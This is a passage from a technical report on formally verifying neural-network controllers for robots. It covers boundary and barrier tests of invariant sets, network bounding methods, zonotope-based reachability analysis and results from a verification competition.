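| Wagons | 2 of 8 | 16 | 8 | 8,120 | 1,629 s |

When the network grew from 32 to 512 neurons, the number of pieces grew about 15-fold, roughly in line with the number of neurons, but the time grew 162-fold. Each piece took longer because more lines might cut it. Arranging 256 neurons in eight layers instead of two made little difference.

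Dimension matters much more. With 16 neurons, going from two dimensions to eight multiplied the number of pieces by 219. This probably understates the effect of dimension, because 16 ReLU-type units have only 2^16 = 65,536 on–off patterns, which limits the number of pieces.

The wagon test measures only how fast the algorithm runs. Its set allows each position to be between 0 and 1 and each speed to be at most the position, so it includes states where a wagon is at its upper limit and still moving outward. Like the box in the previous section, this set cannot be made invariant by any controller, so the correct answer is "not invariant" for every network. The published algorithm checks every vertex even after finding a violation, so the times still reflect a full check.

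### Walking from piece to piece

A program can also explore the pieces one at a time. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, start in one piece, use linear programs to find its sides, and cross each side into the neighbouring piece by changing the on–off pattern. Unlike a program that cuts layer by layer, this one can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe piece, and it only has to store the patterns of the pieces it has visited. Vincent and Schwager report that a few hundred neurons can produce 100,000 to a million pieces, and they analysed an aircraft-taxiing system with about 100,000 pieces.

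Crossing a side is harder when several units switch on the same line, as both units do at p2 = 0 in the network 1 − |p2|. A program that switches only one of them looks for a piece where both are on or both are off, and finds only the line itself. If it stops there, it misses half the wall, and a missed piece can make a proof false.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) present a program that switches all the units on a shared line together. They report that RPM gave incorrect results on two of their test networks, in which many lines cross at the origin. Their program is also faster because, once one layer has cut the room into pieces, many processor cores can process the pieces independently.

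Cutting ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons and five inputs, into 39,835 pieces took 8 seconds on a 64-core processor. RPM took 350 seconds. A network with 512 neurons and eight inputs had 6,370,164 pieces and took just under 16 minutes, while RPM and another recent program did not finish within an hour. Another eight-input network, with 128 neurons, had only 734 pieces, so the running time is hard to predict from the size of the network.

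Yarbrough and colleagues use the pieces to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at a resting point, but the same list would also work for a boundary check. The worst case remains hard even with faster programs. Finding an input at which a ReLU network violates a given linear inequality is NP-complete, and even counting the pieces of a network with one hidden layer is #P-complete, which is at least as hard.

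### Bounding the network on a whole face

To prove safety, it is enough to show that the outward speed is never positive anywhere on a wall. We can do this with an upper bound on that speed, without computing the velocity at every point or cutting the network.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get such a bound. It replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network. The resulting bound can be very loose. For p1 between 0 and 3, the two-unit network, max(0, 5 − p1) − max(0, 4 − p1), always outputs 1. The first unit's range is 2 to 5 and the second's is 1 to 4, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between −2 and 4, because it treats the two units as if they could have different values of p1.

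CROWN, a widely used bounding method, bounds each unit above and below by affine functions of the input. Here both units are on throughout, so their formulas are 5 − p1 and 4 − p1, and the difference is exactly 1. CROWN loses precision only at units that may switch within the range. If z can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, then max(0, z) is at most 0.5z + 0.25 and at least αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. This applies to the second unit when p1 is between 3.5 and 4.5. With α = 1, CROWN bounds the command between 0.5 and 1, which is exact. With α = 0, the upper bound is 1.5. The program α,β-CROWN optimises these slopes and, if the bounds are still too loose, splits the problem into cases.

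Affine bounds also preserve how the control input u depends on the state. Suppose x1' = x2 + u and the network computes u = −x1 − x2. On the face x1 = 1, with x2 between −1 and 1, the rate x1' is −1 everywhere. A program that bounds x2 and u separately gets the ranges [−1, 1] and [−2, 0], so its upper bound on x1' is 1 and the test fails. With an affine bound on u, the x2 terms cancel and the test passes.

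Harapanahalli and colleagues use such bounds to test boxes for forward invariance. They bound the velocity on each face, and if the upper bound on the outward speed is zero or negative on every face, the box is forward invariant.

If each face of a box that passes the test moves inward at its bounded speed, every smaller box along the way is also invariant. Running the process backwards gives larger invariant boxes until the test fails. In an example with a leader vehicle and a follower (eight states in total), this produced 93 nested invariant sets, which were boxes in transformed coordinates.

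The leader's network had learned to avoid four round obstacles, but the first certified set reaches at most 0.06 from the resting point in each of the leader's position coordinates, and the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 away. That certificate therefore covers the leader only near its destination, not on its way past the obstacles.

### From boxes to polytopes

Harapanahalli and Coogan extended the test to convex polytopes. In their hexagon from the previous section, x1, x2 and x1 + x2 each lie between −1 and 1. If we call these quantities y1, y2 and y3, these limits describe a three-dimensional box, and the possible states lie on the plane y3 = y1 + y2, which cuts the box in a hexagon.

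The plane tightens the bounds. On the face y1 = 1, its equation becomes y2 = y3 − 1. Since y3 is at most 1, y2 cannot be positive, so the program reduces the range of x2 from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0] before it bounds the velocity. Without this step, the upper bound on x1' = x2 would be 1, and the test would fail.

There are many ways to convert y back into x, because y has one more coordinate than it needs. They all agree on the plane, but they give different bounds. With the standard choice, the pseudoinverse, the rate on the slanted face is −(2/3)(y1 + y2 + 2y3). On that face y3 = 1, and the program uses only the fact that y1 and y2 are each between 0 and 1, so its upper bound on the rate is −4/3. If it instead sets x1 = y1 and x2 = y3 − y1, the rate becomes −2y3, which gives the exact value of −2, but the bound on the face x2 = 1 worsens from −1 to 0. Harapanahalli and Coogan's program searches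 for a good conversion while it trains the network.

The program computes the bounds for all the faces together on a graphics processor, so it can certify a polytope in a single evaluation. The evaluation is fast enough to repeat at every training step.

They compared their method with FI-ODE, which trains a controller first and then checks many samples on the boundary of a candidate set. The test system was a segway, a balancing two-wheeled vehicle, modelled with three states and eleven parameters that could each be wrong by 2 percent. Their method took 150 seconds, including 139 to compile the program, while FI-ODE took 2,758 seconds (about 46 minutes). But the set they certified had a volume of only 0.00152, about a hundredth of FI-ODE's 0.158, which makes it roughly 4.7 times smaller in each of three directions. They suspect this is because they fix the polytope's shape in advance, whereas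 FI-ODE can shape its set during training. The larger set may well be worth the extra time for a vehicle that has to recover from a push.

The advantage of their method is clearer in high dimensions. For the platoon of 28 vehicles from the previous section, which has 56 states, setup took 478 seconds and training took 1,040 seconds. The polytope has 168 faces, and the guarantee holds even if each vehicle's acceleration differs from the model by up to 10 percent. The training had no objective other than passing the test, so the experiment shows that the certificate scales to many states, but not that a network can pass the test while also driving well.

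### Complete tests and merely sound ones

Both kinds of test are sound, so a set that passes either one is invariant. Jouret and colleagues' test is also complete for the systems it covers, so every invariant set passes. When a set fails, their test gives a point where the velocity is directed out of the set. A set that fails a test based on bounds may still be invariant.

Harapanahalli and colleagues show that the tightest possible bounds would close this gap, because a box would then pass exactly when it is invariant. For a linear system with a ReLU network, a mixed-integer program can compute these bounds, using one binary variable for each unit that might switch. This is practical for small networks, but in the worst case the solver has to search through as many on–off patterns as the exact method.

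A program can also split a face into smaller parts and bound the velocity on each. The bounds are usually tighter on smaller parts, so if the true velocity points inward with some margin, enough splitting will normally prove it. If the velocity is exactly parallel to the face somewhere, the bound may stay slightly above zero however small the parts become. Splitting also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, because halving every side of a face of a 56-dimensional box would produce 2^55 parts.

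The same bounds could be used for obstacles by reversing the sign and requiring that the lower bound on the speed away from the obstacle is never negative. Harapanahalli and Coogan's theorem covers only convex polytopes, but Nagumo's condition can also be checked on an obstacle's faces.

The user also can't tell from a failed test which set to try next. Song and colleagues criticize the box test for this, since growing a family of nested sets requires starting from one that passes. This is one reason they change the coordinates until a chosen box passes.

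### Disturbances

Suppose a disturbance w adds to the velocity, and each of its components is between −δ and δ. On a face with row a, the disturbance can increase the outward speed by at most δ times the sum of the |a_k|. Both kinds of test must therefore check that the inward speed without the disturbance is at least that large. For example, if the floor can make the robot drift at a speed of up to 0.05 in any direction, the network must command a speed of at least 0.05 away from each wall when the robot touches it.

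No such simple formula exists when the uncertainty is in the parameters of a nonlinear model, as with the segway. Harapanahalli and Coogan split each of the eleven parameter ranges in two, compute bounds for all 2^11 = 2,048 combinations, and use the worst.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, certify a related property called dissipativity, which limits how strongly disturbances can affect the system's performance. They train a controller and its certificate together, search for states that violate the certificate, and add those states to the training data. They then use α,β-CROWN to verify the result on the nonlinear system itself. The certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a classical method based on matrix inequalities.

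### When the network sees the wrong state

The controller may receive x + e instead of the true state x, where each component of the error e is between −ε and ε. The robot can still leave the room only at a wall, but when the robot is there, the network's input can be anywhere within ε of the wall.

With ε = 0.1, the two-unit network fails at the right-hand wall, as the first section showed. Moving both switching points 0.1 to the left gives max(0, 4.9 − p1) − max(0, 3.9 − p1), which passes there. However, the robot may now stop anywhere between 4.8 and 5, depending on the error.

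For a single integrator, the velocity depends only on the observed position, so the exact test has to check each affine piece throughout its overlap with a band of width 2ε around the face, not just on the face. Half of this band lies outside the room or inside the block, and the program has to cut the network into affine pieces there too, even if the training data included no positions in that half. If the velocity also depends directly on the true state, as in a double integrator, the program has to consider pairs of true and observed states. Within each piece, the outward speed is still affine in the pair, so checking vertices still works, but the dimension doubles.

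The corners of the block also become more restrictive. In the previous section, a continuous controller had to satisfy the conditions for both faces at the corner (1, 1). Now it has to satisfy both for every observation in a square of side 2ε around that corner. In a doorway narrower than 2ε, some observations are compatible with touching either side, so the only safe sideways command for them is zero.

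For methods based on bounds, Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest bounding the network on a box enlarged by the possible error. Their remark changes only the box, but the program must also evaluate the affine bound at the observed state. Suppose the network computes u = −x and the observed state is x + e. The affine bound is −x on a box of any size, but the actual command is −x − e. A program that enlarged the box but evaluated the bound at the true state would miss the error entirely.

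The proof covers every error within the limit, whether it comes from noise or from an attacker. An attacker can push the robot towards the wall at the worst moment every time, which random noise may rarely do, so a controller that does well on average in noisy simulations may still fail under attack.

An attacker may instead change the raw sensor data, and a small change to an image can cause a large error in the estimated position. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a safety filter for this case. A neural network estimates the state from an observation that an attacker may have changed by up to ε in each component. While the system is running, the filter bounds the network's output over all observations that could have been the true one, and widens the result by the network's known estimation error. This gives a box that contains the true state. The filter accepts the controller's command only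 if it is safe for every state in the box under the worst disturbance, and otherwise replaces it with a safer one.

### Nonlinear and unknown dynamics

The vertex test works because the velocity is affine within each piece. A robot that drives at speed 1 with heading θ has p1' = cos θ, which is not affine in θ. If headings at the right-hand wall range from −120° to 120°, the outward speed is −0.5 at both ends but 1 at 0°, so checking only the ends would miss the collision. Jouret and colleagues suggest approximating nonlinear dynamics with a second piecewise affine network. The vertex test would then work, but a proof would also need a bound on the approximation error.

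Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, keep the exact dynamics. They consider sets of the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is continuous and piecewise affine. Our room with the block is such a set, with

h = min(5 − |p1|, 5 − |p2|, max(|p1|, |p2|) − 1).

Ren and colleagues prove that the set is invariant exactly when, in each affine piece of h that contributes a face to the boundary, the velocity does not reduce h anywhere on that face. This holds for any locally Lipschitz dynamics, including a nonlinear robot with a neural network controller. An earlier exact method also checked combinations of pieces that meet at the boundary, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Ren and colleagues avoid checking combinations by using the result behind the corner rule in the previous section, that testing with the Clarke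 tangent cone is equivalent to testing with the ordinary tangent cone. However, checking a face requires solving an optimisation problem, which may be hard for nonlinear dynamics. If a solver finds a point where the condition fails, the set is not invariant.

A network may also be part of the dynamics instead of the controller, for example when engineers train one to correct a physical model's errors. Ye and colleagues use bounds on such a network to compute inner and outer approximations of the largest controlled invariant set.

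In *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026) use a recorded sequence of inputs and states to find a controller that makes a given polytope invariant for a system whose matrices are unknown. The controller is not a neural network. The guarantee of invariance assumes that the disturbance is bounded and that the user knows which nonlinear functions appear in the dynamics.

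Their system moves in discrete steps, so they have to check the whole polytope, not only its boundary. If the next state were an affine function of the current one, checking the vertices would be enough, but nonlinear terms can put the worst case in the interior. They add a quadratic term that makes the function convex, because a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a vertex. For example, 0.5 − x² is −0.5 at both ends of the interval from −1 to 1 but 0.5 in the middle. Adding x² gives a constant 0.5, so checking the ends finds the correct maximum. In general, the added term makes the bound somewhat loose. Compared with a method that treats the nonlinear terms as a worst-case disturbance, theirs tolerated nonlinearities up to 188 times larger and certified sets up to 4.1 times larger.

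One proposal for a region with obstacles is a chain of overlapping convex polytopes, each with its own controller. Each controller keeps the robot in its polytope and steers it towards a resting point in the overlap with the next polytope, where the next controller takes over.

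## Checking reachable sets against a region with obstacles

The boundary check needs a candidate set. Reachability analysis instead starts from the robot's initial states and follows the reachable set step by step up to a time T.

### The loop

1. Choose a set R0 that contains every possible starting state, and test it.
2. Bound the network's output over the current set R(k), with the methods of the previous section.
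3. Apply the dynamics to every state in R(k) and every command within the bounds. The result, or a simpler set that contains it, is R(k+1).
4. Test R(k+1) against the safe set. If it passes, return to step 2 until time T.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) show by induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that each of these sets contains the true reachable set. R0 contains all the starts. If R(k) contains every state the robot can occupy at step k, step 3 moves all of them, so R(k+1) contains every state it can occupy at step k+1. Extra states in R(k) can only make R(k+1) larger. So if every set passes the test, the controller is safe from every start at every step up to T.

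A failed test proves nothing, because the surplus states may have caused it. Xie and Alanwar's program therefore returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN.

### Testing one convex set

The safe set is not convex, but most programs keep each R(k) convex, so step 4 takes little computation. The program uses the row-by-row containment test from the section on polytopes to check that R(k) lies in the room.

Each obstacle then takes one linear program. For an obstacle with rows a_i·x < b_i, the program finds the largest t for which some point x of R(k) satisfies a_i·x + t ≤ b_i in every row. If t is positive, that point is inside the obstacle; otherwise, R(k) at most touches the obstacle. If R(k) and the obstacle are both boxes, no linear program is needed, because they are disjoint if their ranges do not overlap in at least one coordinate.

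This check needs one linear program per obstacle. R(k) avoids all ten boxes exactly when it avoids each of them, so ten linear programs are enough, whereas choosing one side for each box earlier gave 1,048,576 combinations.

Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, apply the same two-part test to traffic. Each car's reachable set must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and the area the self-driving car could occupy must not overlap the area any other car could occupy. To save time, they train a neural network to predict the reachable sets. A predicted set may leave out states that the car can reach, so passing the test does not prove that the cars are safe.

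### A false alarm

Let the robot start anywhere on the segment from (−1, −3) to (1, −3), two units below the block, and pass the block on whichever side is nearer. It receives a new velocity command every second from this network:

u1 = max(0, p1) − max(0, −p1)
u2 = 4 max(0, p1 − 1) + 4 max(0, −p1 − 1)

The first line equals p1, so the robot moves away from the centre line. The second line is zero while |p1| ≤ 1, so the robot climbs only when it is clear of the block's width.

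| Start | After 1 s | After 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | (−2, −3) | (−4, 1) |
| (0, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, −3) |
| (0.5, −3) | (1, −3) | (2, −3) |
| (1, −3) | (2, −3) | (4, 1) |

No starting state leads to a collision within two seconds. At two seconds, the reachable set is a bent line from (−4, 1) down to (−2, −3), across to (2, −3) and up to (4, 1), with the block between its two arms. The smallest convex set containing this line is the trapezoid with those four corners, which covers the whole block. The linear program returns t = 1, at the centre of the block. Tighter bounds on the network cannot remove this false alarm, because every convex set that contains the line also contains the trapezoid.

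Splitting the start set does remove it. The starts with p1 ≥ 0 lead to a line whose convex hull is the triangle with corners (0, −3), (2, −3) and (4, 1). Every point of the triangle satisfies p2 ≤ p1 − 3, and every point of the block satisfies p2 > p1 − 2. The linear program now returns t = −0.5, so the triangle misses the block. The other half is its mirror image, and two runs of the loop prove that the controller is safe at each step.

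A program that stores only boxes needs more pieces. The smallest box around the triangle, with p1 from 0 to 4 and p2 from −3 to 1, still overlaps the block. If the program cuts the starts again at p1 = 0.5, one of the two resulting boxes lies flat along p2 = −3 and the other has p1 ≥ 2, so both miss the block. By symmetry, four pieces are enough.

The number of pieces grows quickly with the dimension, as it does when splitting a face, but a program can save work by splitting only the pieces that fail the check.

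### How the error grows

Each pass of the loop starts from a set that may already be too large, so errors compound. Suppose one coordinate follows p⁺ = p + u with the controller u = −0.5p, which halves the distance to the target at every step. If p lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that keeps only these two ranges adds them and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next p. After five steps its range is ±7.6, wider than the room, although the true range is ±0.03.

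The shape of the set can cause the same problem even when the model of the dynamics is exact. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin. A rotated square no longer fits in a box of the same size, so the program must use one about 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide, an error engineers call the wrapping effect.

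### Crossing an obstacle between two steps

A robot that moves at 5 m/s covers 2.5 m in half a second. It can therefore move from p1 = −1.2 to p1 = 1.3, straight through a block 2 m wide, and pass the test at both points.

To rule this out, the program has to test a set that covers the whole step. If the velocity is constant during the step, the robot moves along a straight segment, so the convex hull of R(k) and R(k+1) contains every position in between. In the example above, the robot only moves along p2 = −3 during the first step. The right half of its possible positions after one second is the segment from (0, −3) to (2, −3), which is the bottom edge of the triangle. The triangle therefore covers the whole second step, and the proof holds between samples too.

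If the path curves, the program has to add a margin. Xie and Alanwar's certificates cover only the discrete-time model. They explain that guaranteeing safety for the machine's continuous motion requires two more bounds, one on the numerical integration error in each step and one on the motion during the step.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A better way of storing sets avoids some of the growth. A zonotope is the set of all points

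c + ξ1 g1 + … + ξm gm, with every ξ between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, the vectors g_i are the generators and the numbers ξ_i are the factors. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis. A program applies a matrix to a zonotope by multiplying the centre and each generator by that matrix. The result is exact, so a rotated square stays a square of the same size. The largest value of a·x over the zonotope is a·c + Σ|a·g_i|, so checking a wall takes one sum.

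The factors also record how quantities depend on each other. In the one-dimensional example, p = ξ and u = −0.5ξ, so their sum is 0.5ξ and the range shrinks as it should. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) call this property memory in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*.

However, a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent even the triangle above. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations that the factors must satisfy, and can represent any convex polytope. A star set has the same form, c + Σ α_i v_i, but restricts its coefficients with linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. The extra detail takes more storage. For Fan and colleagues' vehicles, a star set takes on the order of 100,000 numbers, and their simplified zonotopes on the order of ten.

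The image of a star set under a ReLU unit can be computed exactly. If the unit's input z may have either sign, the program splits the set in two. One part gets the extra constraint z ≤ 0 and the output 0, and the other gets z ≥ 0 and the output z. Xiang, Tran and colleagues did this with polytopes, one layer at a time, in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018). Each part is convex, so the fast test still works, but a layer of 20 units can split a single polytope into up to 1,048,576 parts, which all then enter the next layer.

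### Hybrid zonotopes

Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, introduced a representation that keeps all the parts in one object. It adds binary factors, which can only be −1 or 1. A hybrid zonotope is the set of all points

x = c + G_c ξ_c + G_b ξ_b, where A_c ξ_c + A_b ξ_b = b.

The continuous factors ξ_c lie between −1 and 1, the factors ξ_b are binary, and the columns of G_c and G_b are the generators. Each choice of the binary factors gives a constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with N binary factors is a union of up to 2^N convex pieces. Conversely, every finite union of convex polytopes is a hybrid zonotope.

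The strips on either side of the block need one binary factor β:

p1 = 3β + 2ξ1 and p2 = 5ξ2.

When β = 1, p1 runs from 1 to 5, and when β = −1, from −5 to −1. The equations p1 = ξ1 and p2 = 3β + 2ξ2 describe the rectangles above and below the block. Together the two hybrid zonotopes cover the safe set.

A general formula for the union of several sets gives each set a selector that is 0 or 1, requires the selectors to add up to 1, and uses extra equations to force the factors of every unselected set to zero. With the version in *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026), the four rectangles around the block need 16 continuous factors, four binary factors and nine equations. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) proves that such a union can preserve sharpness, which means that letting the binary factors take fractional values gives exactly the convex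 hull. This is the best possible starting point for a solver, but the convex hull of our safe set is still the whole room, so the solver has to branch before it can exclude the block.

Hybrid zonotopes also support set differences. Bird's dissertation, *Hybrid Zonotopes*, derives formulas for unions, complements and containment. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) uses a set difference that removes only the obstacle's interior, which matches our rule that the robot may touch the block. A program can therefore build "room minus block" directly from the two boxes. This helps when the start set has a hole, for example when the program must check whether every safe state leads to another safe state.

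### The exact image of a ReLU network

A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU unit y = max(0, z) exactly. If z lies between −L and U, with L and U positive, the encoding uses a variable b that is 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ U·b
y ≤ z + L(1 − b)

The second and fourth lines give y = z when b = 1, and the first and third give y = 0 when b = 0. L and U serve the same purpose as the constant M for obstacles, so they must not be too small. If z cannot change sign, the unit is affine and needs no binary variable.

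Ortiz and colleagues express the same description as a hybrid zonotope. The graph of a ReLU unit consists of two straight segments. They take a parallelogram with these segments as two of its edges and intersect it with one of two shifted copies, each sharing one of those edges. The value of a binary factor determines which copy is used. Each unit needs one binary factor, four continuous factors and two equations. Connecting the layers adds one more equation per unit.

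The program intersects this description of the network with the current set and applies the dynamics to get the exact reachable set one step later. Each step adds the network's factors again, so a network with N units adds kN binary factors over k steps. The size of the set's description therefore grows linearly, even though the number of convex pieces may grow exponentially.

Few of the possible pieces exist in practice. Ortiz and colleagues trained a network with 12 hidden units to steer a double integrator to the origin. Only 32 of the units' 4,096 possible on–off patterns occur. They followed a square of starting states, with position from 2.5 to 3 and velocity from −0.25 to 0.25, for five one-second steps. The final set had 60 binary factors, but only eight combinations of their values satisfied its equations. The factors of the final set include those of the first, so each combination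 also identifies the starting states that lead to its piece.

### Is the collision set empty?

To test an exact reachable set, the program intersects it with the obstacle. The intersection is another hybrid zonotope, and a mixed-integer solver searches for factors that satisfy its equations. If there are none, the robot cannot be in the obstacle at that step. Otherwise, the factors identify a real collision and the starting state that leads to it. Unlike the convex test, this test never raises a false alarm for the discrete-time model.

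Bird and colleagues show that letting the binary factors take fractional values, as solvers do at first, gives a convex set that contains the hybrid zonotope. If this set misses the obstacle, the proof is complete. In our example, it covers the block. If the solver then fixes the sign of the starting p1 and tightens the bounds on the other units to match, the relaxed set becomes one of the two triangles, both of which miss the block. Branching thus has the same effect as splitting the start set, but the solver determines where to split.

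Deciding whether a hybrid zonotope is empty is NP-complete, so the worst case remains hard. Chung and Kousik, who also use the test to train networks, report that their method is fast for networks with up to 240 neurons. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) reports that the hybrid zonotopes in PyRAT, a general verification program, work only for small networks so far.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the user limit the number of binary factors. Their method replaces the graphs of some ReLU units, each made of two segments, with the triangle that is their convex hull. If a unit's input z runs from −L to U, the triangle has area LU/2. The area is 0.1 for a range from −0.1 to 2 and 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, so a binary factor tightens the second more. The program ranks the undecided units by this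 area and assigns binary factors to those with the largest triangles. The result is exact with enough factors, and with fewer it is an over-approximation that is faster to compute. Zhang and Xu apply this to recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and compute sets backwards from a target as well as forwards from the initial states.

### Curved sets

Nonlinear dynamics bend the reachable set, so flat-sided pieces fit it poorly. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the factors. The points (ξ, ξ²), for example, form an arc of a parabola, which no finite union of polytopes can represent exactly. Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025), in *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*, add binary factors so that one object can describe several separate curved regions. In their example, four curved obstacles need only two binary factors. The collision test is harder, however,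 because the conditions on the factors are polynomial equations instead of linear ones.

Functions such as the S-shaped sigmoid are not polynomials, so a program must replace them with polynomials and add a bound on the error. Programs usually use a Taylor expansion, which is accurate near one point. Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole range of inputs. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor bounds are 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev bounds are 1.3 times as wide. The Taylor series at 0 converges only for |x| below 0.2, so a higher degree makes its bounds worse.

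In some closed loops, this change alone turned UNKNOWN into PROVEN. It makes no difference for polynomial dynamics, where both methods give identical sets.

### What current programs can verify

A yearly competition compares programs that verify systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's four entrants and 12 test problems. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's bounds on the network with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, for the dynamics. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the dynamics, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. None used hybrid zonotopes.

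Most of the safety requirements are simple in shape:

| Problem | Requirement | Allowed set |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | All four states stay between −2 and 2 for 20 s | A box |
| Cruise control | Distance is at least 10 + 1.4 × own speed for 5 s | A half-space |
| Attitude control | The state stays out of a six-dimensional box for 3 s | Everything outside a box |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Relative altitude is above 100 ft or below −100 ft for 10 steps | Two half-spaces joined by "or" |
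| Navigation | The robot stays out of a square for 6 s and ends in another square | Everything outside a box, then a box |
| Spacecraft docking | Speed is at most 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s per metre of distance for 40 s | A curved, non-convex set |

The navigation problem is closest to our room. The robot starts at rest with both coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1, and has to reach the origin without entering the square where both coordinates are between 1 and 2. Two controllers share the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other, called "robust", was trained using whole sets of states.

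| Program | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 412 s, with recursive splitting | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 135 s, with 640 pieces | Proved in 22 s, with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | Proved in 33 s, with 225 pieces |

For the standard controller, CROWN-Reach split a start region only 0.2 wide into 40 slices in one direction and 16 in the other. Both controllers had to avoid the same obstacle, so the extra work was due to the network.

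A method that splits more is not always better. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and 58 minutes to prove that a drone reaches and holds its target altitude, while CORA took 33 seconds. But on a double pendulum, CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds with 225 pieces and JuliaReach found one in 14 minutes with 72.

Some results cover only part of the requirement. In the aircraft problem, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after most advisories, and the requirement covers every choice. The programs instead used a fixed rule, such as always choosing the middle acceleration. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, CROWN-Reach proved safety under the middle-acceleration rule but found a violation when the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together.

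The way a program models the controller can also change the verification result. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three programs proved that the controller meets its specification. The controller should update its command every 0.05 seconds, but immrax models it as updating continuously. These are two different closed loops, so both results can be correct.

Frequent updates give errors more chances to build up. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds of the test. CORA produced the only proof, and it covers a start set 40 percent as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3 percent of the original volume.

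The docking problem remains unsolved. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set grows too large to prove safety. JuliaReach succeeds only when the range of initial speeds is halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition.

The list of solved problems has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. The controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and no problem has more than one obstacle.

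## Barrier functions for regions with corners and obstacles

Reachability analysis guarantees safety only up to time T. The boundary check and a barrier function both give guarantees without a time limit, but the barrier function's condition also applies inside the safe set. A controller can therefore use this condition to slow the system before it reaches a wall or an obstacle.

### From the boundary to the interior

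Let h be a function of the state that is non-negative exactly on the set the robot must not leave. The barrier condition is

h' ≥ −α(h),

where h' is the rate of change of h along the trajectory and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ.

On the boundary, h = 0, so the condition h' ≥ −α(h) becomes h' ≥ 0, which is the boundary test. Inside the set, h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With α(h) = γh, h never falls below h(0)e^(−γt). Outside the set, −α(h) is positive, so h has to rise, which brings the state back toward the set after a disturbance pushes it out.

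The condition is stricter than safety requires. Near the right-hand wall, h = 5 − p1, and the two-unit network from the first section drives the robot toward the wall at speed 5 − p1. The network satisfies the condition with γ = 1 but fails it with γ = 0.5, although the robot never crosses the wall.

The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, some admissible input satisfies the condition. By the main theorem, restated in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (Notomista and Saveriano, 2021), any Lipschitz controller that always picks such an input keeps the set forward invariant, provided the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary. Control barrier functions are usually used in a safety filter, which takes the command from any other controller and finds the closest command that satisfies the condition. For the robots in this report, the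 condition is linear in the command, so the filter can find this command by solving a small quadratic program at every time step. The filter can leave the robot stuck at an unwanted resting point, which a later section discusses.

### One function for the room and the block

A minimum expresses AND, because the smallest of several numbers is non-negative exactly when all of them are. A maximum expresses OR. Together they give the function for the room with the block from the section on boundary checks:

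h = min(5 − |p1|, 5 − |p2|, max(|p1|, |p2|) − 1).

| Position | 5 − \|p1\| | 5 − \|p2\| | max(\|p1\|, \|p2\|) − 1 | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.2, 0) | 3.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0) | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With γ = 1, the robot may approach the block at speed 2 from (3, 0), but only at speed 0.2 from (1.2, 0).

Nesting minima and maxima can express more complicated rules. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) writes "at least two of three constraints hold" as the maximum of three minima, one for each pair of constraints.

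### Where two terms tie

At (3, 0), the robot is equally far from the wall and the block, and two terms of h equal 2. One term falls as the robot moves right and the other as it moves left, so h has a kink and no gradient there.

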